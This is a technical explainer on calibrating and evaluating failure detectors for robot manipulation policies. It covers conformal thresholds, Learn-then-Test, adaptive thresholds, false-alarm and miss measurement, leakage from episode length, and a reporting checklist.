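A failure mode describes how a task fails but not why, although Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that failure modes let corrections target the root cause. A loose camera, mirrored foil and a worn gripper can each cause a failed grasp. If the camera is loose, moving the gripper by hand-written rules may save one grasp, but the robot would need the same help every time. Counting failure modes over weeks could give evidence of the cause. If failed grasps become more common for all cartons after a stream alarm, the camera or the gripper is a likely cause, whereas failures limited to foil-wrapped cartons suggest the foil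 is the cause.

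## Setting the alarm threshold

An operator who picks an alarm threshold by eye can't predict how many false alarms it will cause. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the threshold using only recorded successes and puts an upper bound on the chance of a false alarm.

### The k-th smallest peak

An episode triggers an alarm if its highest score, or peak, exceeds the threshold. The operator therefore collects n successful calibration episodes that played no part in training the validator, and sorts their peaks. To limit false alarms to a share α of successful episodes, the operator uses the k-th smallest peak as the threshold, where

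k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 30 and α = 0.1, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 27.9, so k = 28. The threshold is the 28th smallest peak, which is the third highest.

The rule works if the new successful episode and the 30 calibration episodes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. The new peak is then equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top three, so the chance of a false alarm is 3/31, or 9.7%. In general, the chance is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which is at most α because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). This holds regardless of the quality of the score or the shape of its distribution.

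Taking one peak per episode avoids treating correlated camera frames as independent. It also makes α apply to whole episodes rather than to single steps. A validator that raised false alarms on 10% of steps could easily raise one in a 50-step episode.

Exchangeability fails if the operator calibrates in September and the lamps have dimmed by January. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the bound may not hold in deployment. New tasks also break exchangeability. *SAFE* raised more false alarms than intended on three of five benchmarks when calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones.

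The rule also needs a minimum number of successes, because k can't be larger than n. A limit of 10% requires at least 9 successes, and a limit of 5% requires at least 19. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successes per task with α = 0.05, so the highest of the 19 peaks became the threshold. A single odd success can then set the threshold. With 18 successes, the rule gives an infinite threshold, and the validator never raises an alarm.

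### How far one calibration set can be off

The 9.7% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have collected. An operator normally has only one set, and Agia points out that the bound may not hold for a particular set, although it would hold on average over thousands of them.

For a fixed threshold, the true false-alarm rate is the share of all possible successes whose peaks exceed it. With the third-highest of 30 peaks as the threshold, this rate is above 20% only if at most two of the 30 calibration episodes came from the top 20% of all successes, ranked by peak. If the episodes are independent, this has a 4.4% probability. Repeating the calculation for every possible rate gives a Beta(n + 1 − k, k) distribution, which is Beta(3, 28) here because n = 30 and k = 28. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that this result is exact when the scores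 have no ties.

The distribution has a mean of 9.7% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The true rate has a 41% chance of exceeding the intended 10% and a 15% chance of exceeding 15%. With 300 calibration episodes, the standard deviation falls to 1.7 points and the chance of a rate above 15% falls below 1%. The chance of a rate slightly above 10% stays close to a half, because the rule sets the average just under 10%.

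*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean, while the tail of the distribution gives the chance of an unlucky calibration set. An operator who wants more certainty can set the threshold at a higher peak. If the threshold is the highest of 30 peaks, the true false-alarm rate has a 4.2% chance (0.9³⁰) of exceeding 10%. The average false-alarm rate falls to 3.2%, but the higher threshold will usually miss more failures.

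Reusing the same episodes helps only a little. *Foundational World Models* randomly splits its successful episodes in half 32 times, fits a threshold on one half each time, and averages the results. This reduces the effect of an unlucky split, but not the effect of having recorded unusual episodes.

### A threshold that changes during the episode

A constant threshold can miss suspicious scores when the normal score changes during a task. For the carton robot, suppose the average score in successful episodes is 0.2 while the arm approaches the carton and 0.6 while the gripper closes. A constant threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms during normal grasps, perhaps 0.8, so a suspicious score of 0.5 during the approach causes no alarm.

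Functional conformal prediction sets a limit for every moment of the episode. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed it for data in the form of whole curves, and Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, applied it to their robot validator, FAIL-Detect. *SAFE* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also use it. The calculation has four steps:

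1. Divide the successful calibration episodes into two groups.
2. Use the first group to compute the mean score μₜ and a spread sₜ at each time t. For sₜ, Xu and colleagues mostly use the largest distance from the mean at that time, after leaving out the most extreme episodes.
3. For each episode in the second group, find the largest value of (score − μₜ)/sₜ over the whole episode.
4. Sort these values, choose the k-th smallest as h, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds μₜ + h·sₜ.

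If the spread is 0.05 during the approach and 0.1 during the grasp, and h = 2, the thresholds are 0.3 and 0.8. The score of 0.5 now causes an alarm during the approach but not during the grasp. (The appendix by Xu and colleagues prints the difference in step 3 the other way round, which would measure drops below the mean.)

The proof is the same as for the constant threshold, with each episode's largest scaled deviation in place of its peak, because an episode triggers an alarm exactly when that deviation exceeds h. Only the second group counts towards n, which makes the method harder to use when there are few successful episodes.

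The way the quantile is computed also affects the false alarm rate. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary (1 − α)-quantile, without the correction from n to n + 1, and therefore treats its error level as approximate. With 30 episodes and α = 0.1, the ordinary quantile is the 27th smallest value, and the chance of a false alarm is 4/31, or 12.9%, which is above the 10% target.

A threshold that varies with time can also cause false alarms when a robot is slow. If the gripper closes two seconds later than usual, the normal rise in the score may come when the threshold is low. *ReAP* (2026) tries three ways to align episodes: by time step, by the share of the episode that has passed, and by a fixed number of stages. The last two depend on the episode's length, which isn't known in advance at runtime, so a live system would have to use the time limit or an estimate.

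*ReAP* also combines two scores, one for failures in progress and one for predicted failures. It calibrates each separately and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. If each score has a false-alarm limit of 10%, the combined false-alarm rate can reach 20%. To keep the combined rate within 10%, an operator could calibrate each score at 5%.

A threshold can fail when conditions change, whichever time axis it uses. In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved a camera up by 10 cm during the episode, and thresholds from the original setup still worked well. On a physical robot that folded towels and wiped up spills, they started with a crumpled towel or replaced a white towel with a green one. With the original thresholds, some detectors then flagged every episode, including the successes. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm.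 Thresholds calibrated on successes from the changed setting worked better, but collecting those successes takes time, and the operator has to know that the setting has changed.

### Why successes alone do not limit misses

Both kinds of threshold depend only on successful episodes. With a threshold of 0.7, the validator catches most failed episodes if they typically peak at 0.9, but misses most of them if they typically peak at 0.6. The calibration data, the threshold and the bound on false alarms are the same in both cases.

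A validator that gave every episode a random peak score would still meet the false alarm limit. With 30 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, its false alarm rate would average 9.7%, within the 10% limit, but it would miss an average of 90.3% of failures.

Agia accepts this limitation for STAC, the action-consistency detector in Sentinel, on the grounds that a system with frequent false alarms is impractical. The bound also does not cover successes under unfamiliar conditions or the combination of STAC with a vision-language model.

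*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets a threshold for recognizing a condition from recordings in which the condition occurred. This limits the chance of missing the condition in a new recording, but not the chance of detecting it when it is absent. To limit both errors, a validator needs labelled examples with and without the condition.

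### Learn-then-Test

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrate their probe, VLA-TuG, on successes and failures together. The operator chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a minimum early detection rate β. An alarm after the failure begins counts as a miss. The method, from *Learn then Test* (2021), accepts a threshold only if the calibration data provide strong evidence that it meets both targets.

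Suppose there are 80 successes and 100 failures, with targets of at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection. A candidate threshold raises 6 false alarms and gives no timely alarm on 50 failures. If its true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of 6 or fewer false alarms would be 0.18%. If its true rate of late or missed detections were 65%, the chance of 50 or fewer would be 0.15%. The p-value for the threshold is the larger of the two, 0.18%. A small p-value means that a threshold that failed to meet either target would be unlikely to produce results this good.

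Testing more thresholds increases the chance of accepting an unacceptable one by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of wrongly accepting at least one of N unacceptable candidates as 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ, if the tests are independent and each has error rate δ. With δ = 0.1 and the 181 thresholds that Podolinsky and colleagues consider, this is almost 100%. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the tests are not independent and the actual risk would be lower, but still well above 10%.

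The remedy is to test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first one that fails. The procedure can accept an unacceptable threshold only if the first unacceptable one it reaches passes by chance. A single pass from the lowest threshold upwards would usually stop immediately, because very low thresholds cause too many false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore start from 40 points and move upwards from each. They require a p-value of at most 0.25% at every step, so the total risk is at most 40 × 0.25%, or 10%.

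With at least 90% confidence, every accepted threshold meets both targets on episodes exchangeable with the calibration data. The procedure selects the accepted threshold with the highest early detection rate in the calibration set.

Sometimes the procedure accepts no threshold. If successes and failures have similar scores, any threshold low enough to catch the failures also causes too many false alarms. The procedure can also reject every threshold because there are too few episodes, even if the score is good. In the example, a seventh false alarm would raise the p-value to 0.53% and the threshold would fail, although 7 of 80 is less than half the permitted rate. For a false-alarm limit of 10%, the procedure needs at least 57 successes, even if none of them causes a false alarm. The physical-robot data had only 12 to 14 calibration successes per run, so Podolinsky and colleagues tested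 the method only in simulation.

### What the joint guarantee achieved

Podolinsky and colleagues compared Learn-then-Test with the peak rule, which they call max-conformal, in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. Each run had its own calibration set of 66 to 90 successes and 92 to 120 failures. In the table, "certified" means that Learn-then-Test returned a threshold, and its percentages refer only to certified runs.

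| False-alarm limit | Early detection target | Certified runs | Learn-then-Test, new tasks: false-alarm limit met | Learn-then-Test, new tasks: early target met | Peak rule, seen tasks: false-alarm limit met | Peak rule, new tasks: false-alarm limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 71% | 57% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 57% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 75% | 57% | 7% |
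| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 57% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 80% | 64% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 90% | 71% | 0% |

On new episodes of seen tasks, Learn-then-Test met both targets in every certified run. The peak rule met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs, which is consistent with its guarantee because the guarantee applies to the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets. With a limit of 20%, for example, the rate averaged 19.2%. With 80 calibration successes, the Beta distribution gives only about a 55% chance that the true rate for any one calibration set is within that limit.

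Learn-then-Test is more reliable partly because its thresholds target a false alarm rate well below the limit. With a limit of 20%, it gave 10.4% false alarms on seen tasks and caught 58% of failures in time. The peak rule gave similar results with a limit of 10%, at 9.3% and 53%. On new tasks, the false alarm rates were 15.5% for Learn-then-Test and 15.6% for the peak rule. The Learn-then-Test figure for new tasks covers only the seven certified runs, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that an operator could get much of the same protection by giving the peak rule a stricter limit. The peak rule would still give no warning that the early detection target was out of reach.

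Neither method has a guarantee on new tasks, because the episodes are not exchangeable with the calibration data. Learn-then-Test met its false-alarm limit in 40% to 86% of certified runs and its early detection target in 57% to 90%. The peak rule met its false-alarm limit in at most 21% of runs in the table. With a limit of 10%, it did so in 50% of runs, but Podolinsky and colleagues list no certified Learn-then-Test runs at that limit. The percentages are rough, since one run out of seven is 14 percentage points and some runs shared the same new tasks.

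Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the targets. This share partly reflects the choice of targets. For each false-alarm limit, Podolinsky and colleagues chose the highest early detection target that the method could certify in at least half the runs, so a lower target might have been certified more often. The 90% confidence applies strictly only if an operator fixes both targets beforehand.

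### Moving the threshold during operation

A threshold can also adapt as conditions change. The validator in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, which updates its scores from episode outcomes, adjusts its threshold τ after each successful episode:

τ ← τ + η(A − α)

Here A is 1 if the episode triggered an alarm and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a successful episode without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The changes cancel out when one in ten successful episodes triggers an alarm. The peak rule gives the starting value.

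This rule limits the long-run false-alarm rate without assuming exchangeability. After N successes, the total change in the threshold is η times the difference between the number of false alarms and αN. The validator clips its peak scores to between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is above 1, no alarm is possible and it falls again, and once it is below 0, every success triggers an alarm and it rises. The threshold therefore stays within a range of width 1 + η, which gives

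|false-alarm rate − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηN) = 21/N

After 1,000 successes, the false-alarm rate is within about 2 percentage points of 10%, even if the lamps or camera have changed. After 100 successes, the bound allows a difference of 21 points, so it is of little use. It also applies only to the average over the whole period, so it can hold despite a week with many false alarms if several other months had few. Like the peak rule, it does not limit misses.

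The threshold must not move after failures, because an alarm on a failed episode is correct. If it moved after every episode, the rule would push the share of all episodes with an alarm towards 10%. When 40% of episodes fail, the validator could then flag at most a quarter of the failures. On the tasks used to design the method, moving the threshold after every episode raised false alarms on only 0.5% of successes but caught only 29.4% of failures. Moving it only after successes raised false alarms on 8.2% of successes and caught 94.1% of failures. The 94.1% is less impressive than it looks because failed episodes always ran to the time limit. An alarm based only on elapsed time could have caught every failure on the same tasks with 10.1% false alarms, though too late to be useful.

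Across the simulated test sets, the adjusted threshold had a false-alarm rate of 8.2% to 8.9%, close to the 10% target, while *SAFE*'s fixed threshold had a rate of 8.2% to 23.2%. After most sudden changes, the adjusted threshold's rate was still close to the target, at 9.9% to 11.7% over the first 20 episodes.

The adaptive threshold failed when the light and the objects changed together, and false alarms rose to between 19% and 37%. In the hardest of these conditions, the policy failed on 78% of episodes, which leaves only about 13 successes in a block of 60. If the scores of successful episodes rise by 0.3, the threshold catches up only after at least seven false alarms, more than half of those successes. A larger η would make it catch up faster but would also make it less steady in normal operation.

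The rule also needs a report of each episode's outcome. If a failure that triggered an alarm is recorded as a success, the threshold rises by 0.045, and it takes nine successes without an alarm to undo the error. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* tested wrong, late and missing reports only for the part that updates the scores, so their effect on the threshold is unknown.

If every alarm stops the robot, no flagged episode can succeed, so all successes come from episodes without an alarm. Each such success lowers the threshold, which keeps falling until the validator stops almost every episode. If the risk is acceptable, an operator could prevent this by letting a random share of flagged episodes continue and giving their outcomes extra weight.

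## Measuring false alarms and misses

The same validator can have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% if one counts steps and 26% if one counts episodes, so a published rate means little without the procedure behind it. A sound test has five stages, and the evaluator should finish the first four before looking at any test result:

1. Define what makes a case bad.
2. Choose the unit of counting: a step, an episode or an hour of operation.
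3. Divide the data into training, calibration and test sets, keeping each episode whole and reserving some tasks for the test.
4. Fix the alarm threshold on the calibration set.
5. Run the validator on the test set and count its alarms on good and bad cases.

### Altered inputs are not failures

Many tests deliberately create problems, for example by covering part of the camera image. Labeling every altered episode as bad avoids having to check how each one ended, but the resulting error rates measure how well the validator detects alterations rather than failures.

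A detector's measured error rates can depend heavily on whether the evaluator labels episodes by image alteration or by task failure. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, ran the policy OpenVLA on five simulated tasks. It failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images, 83 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the image, and none of 100 with shifted colours. A perfect detector of altered images would flag all 200 altered episodes, and would score 100% if the evaluator labelled all of them as bad. Measured against actual failures, the same detector would catch 83 of 126 (66%) and raise false alarms on 117 of the 174 successes (67%), which is no better than flagging two-thirds of all episodes at random.

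The policy never failed with shifted colours, which is odd given that it failed 43 times with normal ones. Without the shifted-colour episodes, the detector's false-alarm rate falls to 23%, but it still misses a third of the failures. Other data also show that the label "altered" is a poor guide to whether a policy will fail. In the episodes that *Streaming Failure Forecasting* recorded on LIBERO-Plus, the policy SmolVLA failed 14% of the time under changed light and 81% of the time under changed instructions.

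An episode can be labelled as bad from its outcome, but labelling single steps also requires deciding when the failure began. Ma and colleagues watched each episode frame by frame and marked the first step at which the robot clearly deviated from the task. If the robot recovered, they also marked the step where it did so, which means a successful episode can contain bad steps. Mahato and Ren used automatic rules to flag a wrong object, a drop or stalled progress, and discarded any such event if the episode later succeeded. If the carton robot drops a carton, picks it up again and delivers it, an alarm at the drop is therefore correct under Ma and colleagues' labels but false under Mahato and Ren's.

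*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses the timing of successful episodes to set when a failure starts. If the robot has grasped the bowl by a certain step in most successful episodes but never grasps it in the failed one, the paper sets the start of the failure at that step, or at the last drop if that comes earlier.

### Steps, episodes and hours

Suppose a validator raises a false alarm on 0.1% of steps and a successful episode lasts 300 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in an episode is

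1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ = 26%

To keep false alarms below 5% of episodes, the rate per step would have to be under 0.017%.

Steps in a real episode are not independent, so an average of 0.3 alarmed steps per episode could mean that 30% of episodes contain one alarmed step each, or that 0.1% of episodes trigger an alarm at all 300 steps. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who cares about interrupted episodes has to count the episodes with at least one alarm.

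The number of alarms per hour may matter most to the person who has to respond to them. If each episode takes 30 seconds and the robot works without a break, a 26% rate means about 31 interrupted episodes an hour.

AUROC also depends on the unit, sometimes strongly. On tasks seen in training, Ma and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.831 by episode and 0.656 by step for one version of SAFE on the policy π0-FAST. One version of their own detector scored 0.506 by episode and 0.745 by step on OpenVLA, so it was useful for finding bad steps but no better than chance at predicting which episodes would fail.

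### Splitting the data and fixing the threshold

If an episode's near-identical frames are split between the training and test sets, a validator can do well on the test set by memorizing the episode. All frames from an episode therefore have to go in the same set.

Held-out test episodes may still come from tasks used in training. Podolinsky and colleagues used 65% of the episodes from each training task for training, 15% to choose among versions of the probe, 10% to set the threshold, and the last 10% for testing. A separate test set contained only new tasks. In the hardest version of this set, which kept a whole skill, such as pushing a button, out of training, the ranking of methods changed completely. The table gives the early detection rate averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

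| Method | Familiar tasks | Tasks requiring a new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| VLA-TuG | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| SAFE, version with a memory | 62.5% | 30.1% |

A validator that flagged episodes at random from the first step would average 20%, so the method that was best on familiar tasks did worse than random flagging on the new ones.

The evaluator has to choose the threshold and every other setting without using the test set. FIPER's settings came from the test episodes, and *EgoOddball* measured the effect of this by choosing the settings on one half of those episodes and testing them on the other. Accuracy hardly changed, but a version of accuracy that gives more credit to earlier alarms fell by 0.040 on average and by 0.153 on one task.

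### How many alarms are real

The false-alarm and miss rates do not tell an operator how likely an alarm is to be correct, because that also depends on how common failures are. With prevalence π, detection rate d (1 minus the miss rate) and false-alarm rate f, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 2% of episodes fail, and the validator catches 90% of the failures but also flags 5% of the successes (its false-alarm rate). In 1,000 episodes, it catches 18 of the 20 failures and flags 49 of the 980 successes. Only 18 of its 67 alarms are real, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 27%. If 20% of episodes failed, the same validator's PPV would be 82%. To reach a PPV of about 80% when 2% of episodes fail, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.5%.

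An evaluation with many failures can make a validator seem more trustworthy than it will be in daily use. Podolinsky and colleagues derive a minimum positive predictive value (PPV) from the error rates that their calibration guarantees, and report values of 58% to 71%. More than half of their calibration episodes were failures. If only 2% of episodes fail, a guaranteed early detection rate of 35% and a false alarm rate of at most 20% give a minimum PPV of 3.4%. The actual PPV could be higher, since the formula assumes the worst permitted rates.

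Prevalence also matters when choosing between two thresholds. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* reports a test on π0.5 in which 4.9% of episodes failed. About 67% of alarms were real at the threshold that caught 80% of failures, and about 45% at the one that caught 96%.

### How little a small test can rule out

A validator that catches all 60 failures in a test could still have a true miss rate of nearly 5%. If its miss rate is m and the failures are independent, it catches all 60 with probability (1 − m)⁶⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives m = 4.9%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. When there are no misses, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures. With one miss in 60, it rises to 7.7%.

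Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 failures with no misses. If 2% of episodes fail, collecting that many failures takes about 15,000 episodes.

Many robot tests are far smaller. The stove test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had 3 misses in 11 failures and 1 false alarm in 8 successes. These counts are compatible with any miss rate from 6% to 61% and any false-alarm rate from 0.3% to 53%.

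These limits are too optimistic if the failures resemble each other. Suppose the 60 failures come from ten tasks, six per task, and the validator catches either all or none of the failures in each task. The test then contains only ten independent results, and the upper limit on the miss rate is 26%.

### Comparing the usual measures

Researchers summarize validators in several ways, and each leaves out something an operator needs.

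| Measure | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the score ranks bad cases above good ones | Error rates at the chosen threshold, prevalence, timing |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | How many alarms are real as the validator catches more failures | Timing, and the effect of a different prevalence |
| False-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate | The false alarms needed to catch, say, 80% of failures | Timing, and whether the operator could have found that threshold |
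| Early detection rate | The share of failures flagged by their onset | How much time remains to respond |
| AUCPDT | The tradeoff between real alarms and alarm time | Whether the alarm came before the failure began |

Two validators with the same AUROC can perform very differently in use. Suppose validator A scores half of all failures higher than any success, but can't distinguish the other half from successes. Validator B scores half of all successes lower than any failure, but can't distinguish the other half from failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 51% of failures and B catches 2%. AUROC gives equal weight to every false-alarm rate, including those above 50%, which no operator would accept. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore ignore false-alarm rates above 40%.

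The area under the precision–recall curve gives more weight to false alarms when failures are rare, because precision is the same as PPV. But random guessing scores about the failure rate instead of 0.5, so areas from tests with different failure rates aren't comparable.

A false-alarm rate at a fixed detection rate is easier to interpret, and *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports it at 80% detection. But the evaluator usually finds the threshold for that detection rate by looking at the failures in the test set, which an operator can't do in advance. With ten failures, the threshold for 80% detection is the eighth-highest failure score, so one unusual episode can change it a lot.

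The early detection rate depends on the onset labels. It also counts an alarm ten seconds before a cup falls the same as an alarm in the last tenth of a second. An alarm at the first step counts as early even if it is unrelated to the later mistake.

Seligmann and colleagues devised AUCPDT, the area under the penalized detection time curve, to judge accuracy and timing together without onset labels. Each failed episode gets the time of its first alarm as a fraction of the episode, or 1 if there is no alarm. For example, if the alarms in three failed episodes come at 0.2, at 0.4 and never, the average is 0.53. The evaluator computes this average and the precision at every threshold, keeps the thresholds that offer the best tradeoffs, and calculates

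AUCPDT = Σ (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) Tₖ

where Pₖ is the precision at threshold k and Tₖ is the average time. The sum runs from a precision equal to the failure rate, which a validator could reach by flagging everything at once, up to 1. Lower values are better. Suppose half of the episodes fail, one threshold gives a precision of 0.8 and an average time of 0.3, and a stricter one gives 1.0 and 0.6. The area is then 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.21.

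AUCPDT can reverse a ranking based on precision–recall area. On LIBERO-Plus with the policy X-VLA, STAC had a higher precision–recall area than the combined validator VLA-FAIL (1.00 versus 0.94). But STAC's alarms came later, and its AUCPDT was worse (0.31 versus 0.18).

AUCPDT can't exceed 1 minus the failure rate, so a task with many failures gets a low value even if the validator is good. Like the precision–recall area, it is suitable only for comparing validators on the same episodes.

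### The OpenVLA early-warning study

A validator with a very high AUROC can still interrupt the policy constantly. Mahato and Ren tested whether OpenVLA's activations could be used to predict approaching failure. At each step, they recorded the activations at one point in layer 8, 10 or 16 of the 32-layer language model. They then trained a logistic probe on the episodes with the black rectangle. The probe converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. A simpler score used only the direction from the average activations of successful episodes to those of failed ones.

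The test used steps from failed episodes only. A step counted as bad if it was the step of the logged failure or one of the 15 before it. The test therefore measured how well the score reveals when a failure is near, given that the episode will fail. Mahato and Ren also applied both scores, without retraining, to episodes in which they had shifted the camera image sideways. The results for layer 16 were:

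| Score | AUROC, covered image | Precision–recall area, covered image | AUROC, shifted image | Precision–recall area, shifted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Average direction | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.635 | 0.051 |

A third score, action disagreement, does not use activations. It shifts the input image slightly several times and measures how much the policy's actions vary. Its AUROC on the covered images was 0.496, about the same as guessing.

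The precision–recall area of 0.352 is a good result here because bad steps were rare, and a nearly useless score would get about 0.03. STAC got about the same area, 0.35, on a block task in Seligmann and colleagues' tests with X-VLA, but it gave no useful sign of failure there. The same area is a weaker result on that task because failed episodes were much more common than bad steps were in the OpenVLA data.

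The 0.972 does not show that the probe would work on new episodes, because the training and test runs used the same five tasks, starting positions and random seed. A second run with these settings can largely recreate the first, so the probe may recognize a familiar episode and reproduce the time at which it failed. Keeping each episode entirely in one set does not prevent this if the other set contains a near copy. The 0.972 also comes from layer 16, the best of the three layers tested. Layer 10 reached only 0.801.

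On the shifted images, the probe lost most of its advantage over the average direction. Its AUROC of 0.689 was still better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned more than how to recognize a black rectangle. However, these episodes again shared their tasks, starting positions and seed with the training data, so only the type of image change was new. Mahato and Ren acknowledge this and propose a stricter evaluation that uses new starting positions, tests new seeds, tasks and image changes separately, and uses failure times that a person has checked.

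They also measured how often the probe would interrupt the robot. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in episodes with unaltered images, then counted warnings in the same episodes. Warnings were active during 2.63% of steps, but each episode had an average of 3.32 separate warnings. If the warnings were spread randomly over the episodes, about 96% of episodes would contain at least one.

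This number only approximates a false-alarm rate. The images were unaltered, but the policy failed 43% of the time in the main run without alterations, so some warnings may have been correct. The robot also received a dummy action whenever a warning was active, which could have changed the rest of the episode. A proper estimate would require setting the threshold on one group of successful episodes and counting warnings in another, without acting on them.

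### When episode length gives away the outcome

In most simulated tests, an episode stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed episode runs to the time limit. Episode length therefore reveals the outcome, much as a leftover data field revealed the start of each disturbance in TRACE. This can improve a validator's measured results even if it detects nothing wrong. Running totals like STAC's tend to grow with episode length. A score based on an episode's highest value also tends to be higher in longer episodes, which have more chances to produce a high value.

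Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found an extreme case, in which all 262 failures lasted exactly 220 steps, the time limit. A score that only counted policy calls had an AUROC of 1.000 on all 18 validation sets. One of their validators raises its score the longer the robot's hand has stayed almost still. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole episodes but 0.637 over only the early part of each episode.

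The number of policy calls alone also separated successful from failed episodes in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, with an AUROC of 1.000. Successful episodes took a median of 13 calls and failed ones 28. Four detectors scored between 0.444 and 0.629 when limited to the first five calls, which every episode reached. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) reports a similar effect in finding bad training demonstrations, in which the arm dropped a bowl and then kept moving until the time limit. The arm's path length had an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to 0.500 when all demonstrations were cut to the same number of steps. The arm had already released the bowl by the cut in 91% of the bad demonstrations, so the lower AUROC did not come from removing the mistake.

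To test how much the stopping rule matters by itself, *EgoOddball* ran the policy GR00T N1.7 on 816 new episodes and evaluated a validator that used only elapsed time. The validator's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when all episodes continued to the same time limit and 0.965 when they stopped at success.

An evaluator can calculate this advantage from the episode lengths before running any validator. Let D be the largest difference, at any step, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have ended. The best possible balanced accuracy for a clock is then

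½ (1 + D)

If 90% of successes but only 10% of failures have ended by step 150, a clock that flags every episode still running at that step has a balanced accuracy of 0.9. The highest balanced accuracy that such a clock could reach with any alarm step was at least 0.76 in 21 of 25 published sets of episodes from the tests of FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* removes the advantage by cutting all episodes of a task to the length of the shortest one. Elapsed time is then the same for every episode, which makes every comparison between a failure and a success a tie. Ties count as half, so the AUROC of elapsed time is exactly 0.500.

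*Streaming Failure Forecasting* also compares failures only with successes of the same task. Otherwise, a validator could score well by recognizing which tasks are hard. *EgoOddball* calculated that, in SAFE's simulated data, a score based only on each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.843 over all ten tasks together. The clock still had an AUROC of 0.587 on the same combined data after cutting, because the cut came at different times for different tasks.

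Cutting at the shortest episode leaves only the first 16% to 24% of the time limit on four of FIPER's five tasks, so the test can't include failures that develop later. *EgoOddball* therefore also compares episodes at later points, using only those still running. A quarter of the way through the time limit, FIPER's balanced accuracy for pushing the T-shaped block was 0.533, compared with 0.712 over full episodes. On Sentinel's versions of the same task, STAC's balanced accuracy fell from 0.57–1.00 to 0.49–0.63. Later comparisons include fewer successful episodes. On the physical chair-pushing task, only two remained at the quarter mark, too few for a useful estimate.

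Elapsed time is still a legitimate input, since a robot can measure how long it has been working and an unusually long attempt is a reason for concern. But an alarm based on elapsed time alone comes late. On the block-pushing task, it beat FIPER in balanced accuracy, 0.971 to 0.712, but scored slightly lower when earlier alarms received more credit, 0.525 to 0.554.

Even measures that include timing can give a good score to an alarm that always fires at a fixed step. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues included such an alarm in their comparison, and its AUCPDT was clearly better than the reference level in three of four sets of episodes.

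### A reporting checklist

A report on a validator should contain enough information for a reader to repeat the calculations above:

- **Bad cases and stopping rule.** The report should state who or what decided that a case was bad, whether episodes stop at success, and how many failures reached the time limit.
- **Counts.** It should give the numbers of successes and failures as well as the rates, and name the unit. Readers can then work out the PPV for their own prevalence.
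- **Unseen tasks.** Results on familiar and new tasks belong in separate columns. New starting positions and random seeds are the minimum for a test on familiar tasks.
- **Realised false-alarm rate.** The target is no substitute for the rate measured on the test set. With a 5% target, one simple validator in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests had a rate of 7.25% on new episodes of familiar tasks, and one modelled on SAFE had 26.5% on new tasks.
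- **Clustered confidence intervals.** The usual way to compute an interval is to draw episodes at random many times and recalculate the result. If episodes of the same task resemble each other, the evaluator should draw whole tasks instead. For one of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' estimates, this made the 95% interval 2.3 times as wide, and with only ten tasks even that may be too narrow.
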